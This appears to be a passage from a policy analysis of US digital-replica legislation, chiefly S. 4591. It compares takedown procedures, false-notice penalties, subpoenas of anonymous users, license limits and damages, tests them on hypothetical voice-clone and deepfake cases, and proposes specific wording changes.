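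Legal fees matter more than damages in most such cases. A plaintiff who wins automatically recovers reasonable attorney's fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the court finds that the plaintiff did not sue in good faith. Suppose the daughter and the filmmaker each spend $80,000 on lawyers. If the filmmaker's company loses, it pays $25,000 in damages and both sides' fees, for a total of $185,000. If it wins, it still pays its own $80,000 in fees, unless the court finds that the daughter sued in bad faith. So even a filmmaker who is confident of winning might sensibly cut the 45 seconds.

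In copyright cases, judges must apply the same standard to successful defendants as to successful plaintiffs when awarding attorney's fees. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), after the musician John Fogerty defeated a claim that he had copied one of his own earlier songs, whose copyright belonged to someone else. The Court reasoned that a good defense also serves the purposes of copyright. California's replica law for dead celebrities makes the loser pay the winner's fees in every case. Either rule would be fairer to filmmakers than the one in S. 4591, but the *Fogerty* rule suits both sides better because the California rule could deter a session singer with a good but uncertain claim.

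The bill is tougher than copyright law on false complaints. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice owes the greater of $25,000 or the actual damages plus legal fees. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith before sending the notice counts as a knowing misrepresentation.

*Lenz v. Universal Music* shows the value of this rule. In 2007 Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice, but that an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. The case lasted more than ten years, and Lenz had almost no measurable financial loss. A minimum of $25,000 in damages would have made her claim worth bringing.

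The penalty still does not apply to most wrongful notices, because a complainant must consider the exceptions but need not understand them. A politician who sincerely believes that an insulting video is not "bona fide" satire or not "consistent with the public interest" has made no misrepresentation. It is easier to believe honestly that a vague exception does not apply, so more precise wording in the satire clause would also make the penalty more effective.

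The same $25,000 penalty applies to false counter-notices. This is formally even-handed, but an individual who posts a replica risks at least $5,000 for the video and another $25,000 if a court decides that he objected to its removal without considering the law in good faith. Congress could set a lower penalty for individuals, as the bill already does for the replica itself.

### Identifying anonymous users

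Many satirists and whistleblowers have reason to hide their identities. Under S. 4591, a right holder can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering a platform to identify the person who posted a replica. The right holder must submit a copy of the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration. The declaration must state that the purpose is to identify an alleged violator and that the information will be used only to protect rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. No judge considers whether the replica is lawful, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the user.

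State courts usually require more than S. 4591 does before a defamation plaintiff can identify an anonymous speaker. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a politician had to try to notify his anonymous critic and produce enough evidence to support his claim before learning the critic's identity. The Cato Institute notes that the process in S. 4591 comes from copyright law, where Congress designed it mainly to combat commercial piracy.

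Copyright subpoenas can be used to try to identify anonymous critics. A Twitter account called CallMeMoneyBags posted photographs of a woman in tweets mocking the billionaire Brian Sheth. A little-known company acquired the copyright in the photographs and obtained a subpoena to identify the account's owner. Twitter refused to comply, and in 2022 a federal judge in California quashed the subpoena. He found that the tweets appeared to be fair use and that the critic's interest in anonymity outweighed the company's interest in identifying him. The critic's anonymity depended on Twitter's willingness to pay to contest the subpoena.

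An anonymous satirist can also lose his anonymity by contesting a takedown. The counter-notice must include his name, address and telephone number, and a platform must send the complainant a copy of it to restore the video. Someone who uses a replica to mock a violent relative or a foreign government would have to either leave the video down or give the target his address.

Letting a lawyer sign and receive papers for an anonymous uploader would solve much of this problem. Congress could also require a platform that receives a subpoena to notify the user and wait 14 days before disclosing anything, so that the user could ask a judge to intervene. A scammer who cloned someone's voice would get the same notice, but a judge could waive the delay if there was evidence of fraud or danger.

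### Evidence from copyright removals

The copyright system is the best available guide to how often takedown procedures remove lawful material. The Cato Institute reports that studies have found anywhere from 5 to 70 percent of notices to be improper. The range is wide mainly because the studies looked at different senders and defined "improper" differently.

The most detailed research is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), which examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that reached a public archive over six months in 2013. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search. In 4.2 percent, the material plainly did not match the work the complainant claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Another 28.4 percent raised other doubts about validity, such as a possible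 fair use or a description too vague to act on.

Most of those requests came from companies that send them automatically and in bulk, so the researchers also looked at complaints to Google's image search, which came more often from individuals and small businesses. They had serious doubts about 70 percent of these complaints. One person sent more than half of the image complaints, but even without that person's complaints, the researchers had serious doubts about more than a third of the rest.

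A doubtful notice may still be valid, and Google, which had an interest in the subject, helped pay for the research. But the second set of figures is more relevant to replicas, because S. 4591 would let every individual in the country send notices. The studies also understate the difficulty of assessing replica notices. Checking whether a file is a copy of a particular song is fairly easy, while deciding whether a scene is biographical "in manner" or satire is "bona fide" takes legal judgment.

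The researchers also interviewed online services and some of the companies that send notices. Some services said they removed material they thought was probably lawful because they feared liability, and counter-notices were rare. Experiments have produced similar results. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text by the author Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. It then complained in the name of an invented copyright society, and seven of the ten took the text down. The experiment covered only ten providers in one country more than 20 years ago, so it can't establish a rate for today's platforms, but Bits of Freedom knew that every complaint was false.

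YouTube's figures are much larger and more favorable to automated systems. Its *Copyright Transparency Report* for the first half of 2021 counted more than 700 million claims made through Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted recordings. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of them but won about 60 percent of those disputes, so roughly 2.2 million claims failed in six months. Nobody knows how many of the undisputed claims were also wrong. Most Content ID claims only redirect advertising revenue, so uploaders have less reason to object than if their videos had been removed. On the other hand, YouTube's dispute form is online and free, while the equivalent under S. 4591 requires a notary.

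### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule, which has applied to platforms since May 19, 2026, is the nearest American precedent for a federal removal duty covering deepfakes. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

| Step | Copyright law | S. 4591 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
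|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | As soon as technologically and practically feasible | 48 hours |
| Identical copies | Generally need a new notice | User-upload platforms must block later copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known copies |
| Uploader's objection | Signed counter-notice; electronic signature allowed | Counter-notice signed in person before a notary | No procedure |
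| Restoration | 10 to 14 business days after the objection, unless the complainant sues | Optional, after at least 14 days | No requirement |
| False complaints | Damages and legal fees, with no minimum | At least $25,000 | No specific penalty |

About half a year of experience is too little to show how often the 48-hour rule removes lawful material. The act also makes this hard to measure, because platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, and uploaders have no formal way to object, so mistakes leave few records. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported making the conduct a crime but warned before the act passed that people could misuse its removal procedure. In any replica law, Congress should require platforms to report annual figures on notices, refusals and restorations, so that it can correct the procedure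 with better evidence than it had when it wrote this act.

The act's short deadline is easier to justify than a similar deadline for replicas in general. Intimate images cause severe harm within hours, few lawful uses resemble them, and a reviewer can usually see at once whether an image is sexual. None of these reasons applies to a replica of a politician in a documentary.

### Removing first only when speed matters

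Supporters of S. 4591 can point to real improvements. Senator Chris Coons called the bill "a real compromise", according to Roll Call, and Senator Alex Padilla of California said it had substantially improved, though he still had concerns about how the duties would fall on platforms "of all sizes". SAG-AFTRA published an open letter supporting the bill with more than 16,000 signatures. TikTok and YouTube also support it, but both already run large removal systems, so their support is weak evidence that a small forum could handle the duties.

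In AI recommendations quoted by RIAA, the White House asks Congress to prevent people from abusing a replica law "to stifle free speech online". The bill's main safeguard against such abuse is the penalty for false notices, which does little about sincere but mistaken complaints.

Sponsors have a stronger argument in the case of the Maryland school principal, where a faked recording of him making racist remarks spread before anyone could disprove it. A rule that left the recording up while lawyers exchanged letters would have been useless to him. Removing a lawful film for two weeks does less damage than leaving up a recording like that, provided that the film is reliably restored.

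Congress could require a platform to remove material at once if the complainant stated that a reasonable viewer would take it for a genuine recording and explained why it was fake. For any other replica, such as a labeled imitation of the governor's voice, the platform would forward the complaint and give the uploader three days to claim an exception. The work would stay up until a judge ruled if the uploader claimed an exception under her own name or her lawyer's, and the platform would remove it if she did not respond. Under Canada's similar system for copyright, internet providers forward complaints to their customers but do not have to remove anything.

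Some complainants would call every replica deceptive to get the faster treatment. But a court could apply the $25,000 penalty more easily, because checking whether a film carries a visible label is much simpler than deciding whether it is bona fide commentary.

The delay would harm musicians most. Spotify removed "Heart on My Sleeve" two days after it appeared on TikTok, and a required three-day notice period would have kept it up longer. Universal could have sought the profits afterwards, but would have recovered them only if it could find Ghostwriter977 and he had the money. A legislature might reasonably decide that whole songs in a cloned voice, which the exceptions seldom cover, should also come down at once.

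## Testing a draft on concrete cases

Drafters should test a replica law on people harmed by replicas, as well as on filmmakers whose lawful work it might block. A law can leave a harmed person without a usable remedy, usually because of a broad license, a narrow definition, a loose exception or the cost of a lawsuit.

### Where a law protects too little

Harm from licensed replicas is easy to overlook because a person who signs a license seems to have chosen the result. Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, argues that the bill could be worse than no new law because it would legitimize deceptive replicas. In a 2026 article in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, she calls such replicas "deceptively-authorized", meaning that someone had a legal right to make them but the person depicted never knowingly approved that use. A company may clone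 an actor's voice from recordings he made for another purpose, as the plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo* allege, or a manager may control a young singer's voice. These replicas harm the person as much as unauthorized ones do and can mislead the public just as badly.

People can also sign such agreements without noticing. Rothman points out that the terms of service of X and Instagram include licenses to adapt whatever users upload. She worries especially about student-athletes, models and aspiring performers.

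S. 4591 addresses part of this criticism. The committee's text bars a living person from selling the right, caps an adult's licenses at ten years, and keeps creditors from taking the right in a bankruptcy. An adult's license would be valid only if the adult signed it and it included "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". The U.S. Senate version introduced in May 2026 also accepted the signature of an "authorized representative", which Rothman had called "a chilling possibility" in the 2025 bill. The committee removed that option for living adults, so a manager could not sign alone.

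The strength of the description requirement will depend on how strictly courts interpret it. Rothman asks whether "in audio-visual works" would be specific enough. If judges accept phrases like that, an actress who signed one form could find her replica in a sex scene or a political film she would have refused.

The ten-year limit is also weaker than it looks, because a work made under a license can stay in circulation after the license ends. Film distributors need this rule, since few people would finance a film that had to be withdrawn after a decade. But the rule would also let a company generate hundreds of audiobooks in the last month of a license and sell them indefinitely.

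Another problem is the definition of a right holder, which includes anyone who acquired the right "through a license". A management company with a broad license might claim that it can authorize each new use itself. The client could reply that every license needs her signature, but the bill punishes only replicas released "without authorization by the applicable right holder", and the company is arguably a right holder. Congress should let only the individual authorize new uses while she is alive.

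Children would get more protection. A court would have to approve a child's license, which would last at most five years and end when the child turned 18. But a representative could still sign for the child, and works made under the license could stay on sale after that.

Rothman also fears that a broad license could undo part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act by making an intimate deepfake count as authorized. That risk looks smaller, because the act has its own definition of consent, which S. 4591 doesn't change. One sentence requiring specific consent to sexual content would remove the doubt.

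Even a careful license does not protect the audience from deception. If a singer licenses a clone and her fans believe she recorded the album herself, nobody is liable under S. 4591. Rothman wants the law to address this kind of deception, but she acknowledges that courts may strike down mandatory disclosures as compelled speech.

A definition of a digital replica leaves a gap if it covers only close copies when looser imitations can cause the same harm. Suppose a publisher blends the voices of two audiobook narrators into one that resembles both. Both narrators could lose work to the blended voice, but it would not meet Louisiana's requirement of an indistinguishable copy, and it might not be "readily identifiable" as anyone under S. 4591.

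S. 4591 also doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person. Few listeners know a narrator by name, and only people who know a schoolteacher would recognize her voice. Congress should count recognition by people familiar with the individual or her work.

At some point the resemblance becomes too weak to justify a claim. Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" who debuted in 2025, depicts no identifiable person. Rothman thinks actors must tolerate some competition of this kind, as they tolerate reality television and animation, though she leaves open whether training such characters on real performances violates anyone's rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* explains that advertisers in New York must disclose synthetic performers who resemble no identifiable person. Violators owe $1,000 to $5,000, but the statute gives performers no right to sue.

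Some exceptions, such as the one for "fleeting or negligible" uses in S. 4591, help bad actors because they contain no condition about deception. A two-second faked clip of a mayor saying "I took the money," inserted into an hour of genuine footage, would be fleeting in the ordinary sense but could still end her career. A judge might read the word more narrowly, but Congress should make the exception unavailable when the clip misleads viewers about something important.

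The cost of suing mainly affects people who aren't famous. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Popp asked Rothman about students who secretly uploaded pictures of their teachers to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, to make mocking videos. Rothman thought that Pennsylvania's judge-made law might give a teacher a claim, since a student can benefit from a video by gaining followers. But she doubted that teachers would hire lawyers and sue their students.

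Many publicity laws set no minimum damages, so a person whose identity has no market value can win a lawsuit but recover almost nothing. California added statutory damages in 1971 to make claims by ordinary people worthwhile. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) keeps a $2,000 minimum for the heirs of dead performers but gives a living teacher no claim.

S. 4591 is much better on this point. The teacher could send a takedown notice without a lawyer, and if she sued and won, she would recover at least $5,000 and her legal fees. She would still have to find a lawyer willing to sue a teenager who may be unable to pay.

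People can also misuse a strong right. Rothman warned that police officers or politicians might call a genuine recording of misconduct a fake and ask a platform to remove it. The $25,000 penalty for false notices in S. 4591 should deter this fairly well, because an officer knows whether he did what the video shows.

### Seven cases under four designs

The table applies Tennessee's ELVIS Act, New York's amended law on dead performers, S. 4591 and a balancing test to seven uses that neither the person depicted nor their heirs authorized. The balancing test uses factors suggested by the Copyright Office, such as commercial purpose, deception, labeling and harm. The dead people depicted are well-known New York performers who died in 2024 and whose heirs have registered where necessary. The outcomes are predictions, and the quoted words are the main basis for each.

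The uses are:

- A documentary uses an unlabeled clone of a dead singer's voice to read letters she wrote.
- The same documentary adds a caption identifying the clone.
- A studio casts a replica of a dead actor as a detective in a new film.
- A comedian releases a song mocking a living singer in a clone of her voice.
- A campaign advertisement shows a replica of a living opponent reading aloud posts she really published, with a small label in the corner.
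- A man posts a fake video of his neighbor, a private person, ranting about parked cars. Some viewers believe it.
- A publisher clones a living narrator's voice and uses it for new audiobooks.

| Use | Tennessee | New York | S. 4591 | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled letters | Uncertain: "intended to create, and does create" a false impression | Lawful: "documentaries" | Probably unlawful: "false impression" | Uncertain: the film is accurate but misleads viewers about the recording |
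| Labeled letters | Probably lawful: "to the extent" the First Amendment protects the use | Lawful: "documentaries" | Probably lawful: "false impression" | Probably lawful: label and little harm |
| Dead actor as a detective | Probably unlawful: he does not appear as himself | Unlawful: "themself" | Unlawful: "as the individual" | Uncertain: commercial, but he loses no work |
| Parody song | Probably lawful: "to the extent" | Not covered: "deceased performer" | Probably lawful: "bona fide" parody | Probably lawful: one song replaces little of her work |
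| Political advertisement | Probably lawful: "to the extent" | Not covered: "deceased performer" | Probably lawful: "bona fide" criticism | Probably lawful: political speech and accurate words |
| Mocked neighbor | Uncertain: "to the extent" | Not covered: "deceased performer" | Uncertain: "consistent with the public interest" | Uncertain: deception and harm against free expression |
| Audiobooks | Probably unlawful: "makes available to the public" | Not covered: "deceased performer" | Unlawful: "without authorization" | Probably unlawful: the clone replaces paid work |

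In New York, "not covered" means that the new replica right doesn't apply. The older statute on advertising and trade might still protect a living person.

New York's result for the unlabeled letters is probably right. The singer wrote the words, so the film doesn't misrepresent what she thought, and her heirs lose no work. S. 4591 would probably make the director liable, as with *Roadrunner*, and so block an accurate film to prevent little harm. In Tennessee the director may escape liability if she wanted only accuracy, but an estate's lawyer would treat her silence about the clone as evidence of intent. However, New York's broad exception for "documentaries" would also protect a film in which the clone reads letters that the director invented, and the heirs could not sue for defamation because the singer is dead.

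A caption makes the film lawful or probably lawful under all four designs. The director still faces some risk under S. 4591 because a disclaimer is no defense, and in Tennessee she would still have to win the constitutional argument.

All three statutes probably forbid the detective film, although the reasons for restricting it are weak. Davis Wright Tremaine correctly describes the role as one the actor would have been paid to play when he was alive. But the film can't take work from him now that he is dead, and a living actor would lose the part even if the heirs licensed the replica.

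A market for replicas of dead performers is already developing. ElevenLabs has acquired voice rights for John Wayne, Judy Garland and Maya Angelou, according to a news report Rothman cites. She adds that a federal right that lasts after death could push families into selling, because the right's value would be subject to estate tax, though this would matter only for large estates. New York's 2020 law handled this film better because it let a studio proceed with a disclaimer.

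The parody song should survive a legal challenge under every design, though the comedian may have to pay a lawyer to defend it. Under S. 4591, the singer's record company could complain or sue without her involvement. Even if she liked the song, the comedian might need her formal permission to end the dispute.

The political advertisement is harder because the opponent published the words but never spoke them, and the campaign chose her tone and expression. The advertisement may mislead viewers about her manner but not her opinions, so a law that stopped it would probably violate the First Amendment. S. 4591 protects it only if a court accepts it as bona fide criticism, and a state election law might still apply. The campaign could rely on the same exception even if it had invented a damaging post, because the exception has no condition about false impressions.

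New York's replica right does not protect the mocked neighbor. She could sue under Tennessee's law or S. 4591, but a judge would have to decide whether a joke about a private person's parking complaints deserves protection. *Falwell* does not settle that question, because the Supreme Court's rule concerned public figures and officials. A sensible law would protect an obvious joke and give her a remedy for a harmful fake that people believe. Washington's deception test comes closest to this.

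The narrator has a good claim under Tennessee's law and S. 4591. The outcome in New York is uncertain because the publisher, unlike Lovo, is not selling the voice itself.

### The audiobook case in dollars

Suppose S. 4591 is in force and the narrator normally earns $250 per finished hour of recording. The publisher owns the copyright in her old recordings, trains a clone of her voice on them, and releases 40 new ten-hour audiobooks credited to "a digital voice".

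Her lawyer would begin with the definition of a digital replica. The clone probably qualifies, because it is highly realistic and regular listeners recognize it. The publisher could point out that the definition excludes remixing and remastering authorized by the copyright holder, but that argument should fail because she never spoke the words in the new books.

The exceptions don't help the publisher either. A novel read aloud is not news or a documentary about the narrator, and even if the novel is satirical, the satire does not need her voice. The credit doesn't protect the publisher, because a disclaimer is not a defense under the bill. The publisher also knew she had not agreed, which satisfies the knowledge requirement.

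The publisher is a company but not an online service, so it owes $25,000 for each work, or $1 million for 40 books. The narrator's actual loss is much smaller:

- lost fees: 40 books × 10 hours × $250 = $100,000
- the publisher's profits, assuming $5,000 a book, all attributable to the clone: 40 × $5,000 = $200,000

Her damages and the publisher's profits total $300,000. That is less than the $1 million minimum, so she recovers $1 million plus her reasonable legal fees. If those fees are $150,000, the publisher owes $1.15 million, in addition to its own legal fees. The court could also add punitive damages for a knowing violation. If one person had published the books in his own name, the minimum would be $200,000, so he would owe $300,000 instead of $1 million.

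Her lawyer would also write to the shops that sell the books. The shops can avoid liability by removing the books promptly, so the books would probably disappear from sale long before a trial.

This is a strong remedy for someone who has lost most of her work, but the same calculation can be harsh on a filmmaker. The bill doesn't define "work", and in copyright cases courts have often counted television episodes separately. If they did so here, a ten-part documentary with an unlabeled clone in each episode could cost its production company $250,000, even if the heirs had lost nothing. Congress should treat a series as one work and let judges reduce the minimum when the maker reasonably relied on an exception.

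Suppose the publisher had first paid the narrator $2,000 for a ten-year license to use "a digital replica of my voice in audiobooks". If a court finds that description specific enough, all 40 books are lawful. The publisher could make hundreds more books during the ten years and keep selling them afterwards. The narrator would have accepted $2,000 for work that could have earned her $100,000 in the first year.

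If the court finds the description too vague, the license is invalid, but she may still recover little. The publisher would argue that it relied on a signed license and did not know the use was unauthorized. Once her lawyer explained the defect, it could try to avoid liability by promptly withdrawing the books. A publisher may therefore risk almost nothing by using a vague form.

An older contract could be worse for her. The bill imposes liability for conduct covered by a contract only if the parties signed that contract after enactment. A 2015 agreement that gave the publisher rights in all future technologies might therefore let it clone her voice, even if the agreement didn't describe any use.

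### Wording changes that repair the most failures

The most useful change would replace the false-impression conditions in S. 4591 and Tennessee's law with a narrower one. Congress and the states should also add it to the other exceptions, including New York's for documentaries:

> This exception does not apply if the maker knows or recklessly ignores that the work as a whole would materially mislead a reasonable viewer about what the individual expressed or did.

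The condition would allow the accurate letters, with or without a label, and the advertisement with real posts. It would not allow invented letters, an invented post or the mayor's two-second confession. The neighbor could sue if the man knew of or ignored the risk that viewers would believe his video, but an obvious joke would stay lawful. A new Italian criminal offense, described in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, similarly covers deepfakes that can mislead people about their authenticity and cause "unjust harm". The proposed condition does less for the historical record, which production records would protect better than lawsuits by heirs.

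The next change would make lost work the main reason for liability in films, songs and audiobooks:

> A person is liable for releasing a replica without consent if it substitutes for work that a living individual performs for pay.

For these works, the clause would replace the general right to forbid replicas, and the satire exception should not override the clause. A separate claim would cover replicas that mislead people in the way described above. New York's narrator would gain a remedy, and the comedian's single song would remain lawful because it replaces little or none of the singer's work. The studio could cast the dead actor if it made clear that he took no part. Heirs would lose a source of income, so a legislature that wanted to protect them could keep a consent rule for fictional roles for a few years after death.

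Tennessee should also make its exemptions independent of the constitutional argument:

> Each exemption applies whether or not the First Amendment protects the use.

That sentence would let the makers of the labeled documentary, the song and the advertisement rely on the statute itself. Congress should make the same change to the film-music rule in S. 4591, and delete "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" from the satire exception. The conditions on deception and lost work would exclude abuses more precisely than those phrases do.

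Licenses need a rule that lets people refuse particular uses:

> While an individual is alive, only that individual may authorize a replica. A license must identify each work or describe the role and subject, and must separately list any sexual, political or advertising use.

The narrator could then accept cookbooks and refuse erotica. Congress should also bar a company from citing its own vague license as evidence that it lacked knowledge. Rothman would go further and require that the person signing have a lawyer. That would protect people who do not understand the form, but a narrator earning $2,000 could not afford a lawyer unless the publisher paid.

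Private individuals need a cheaper place to bring small claims. The Copyright Claims Board, a federal tribunal, has decided copyright disputes worth up to $30,000 since 2022, and the parties do not need lawyers. Congress could let it hear private individuals' replica claims too. The board's main weakness is that the accused person can refuse to take part, so the mocked neighbor would still need the right to sue in court and recover her legal fees.
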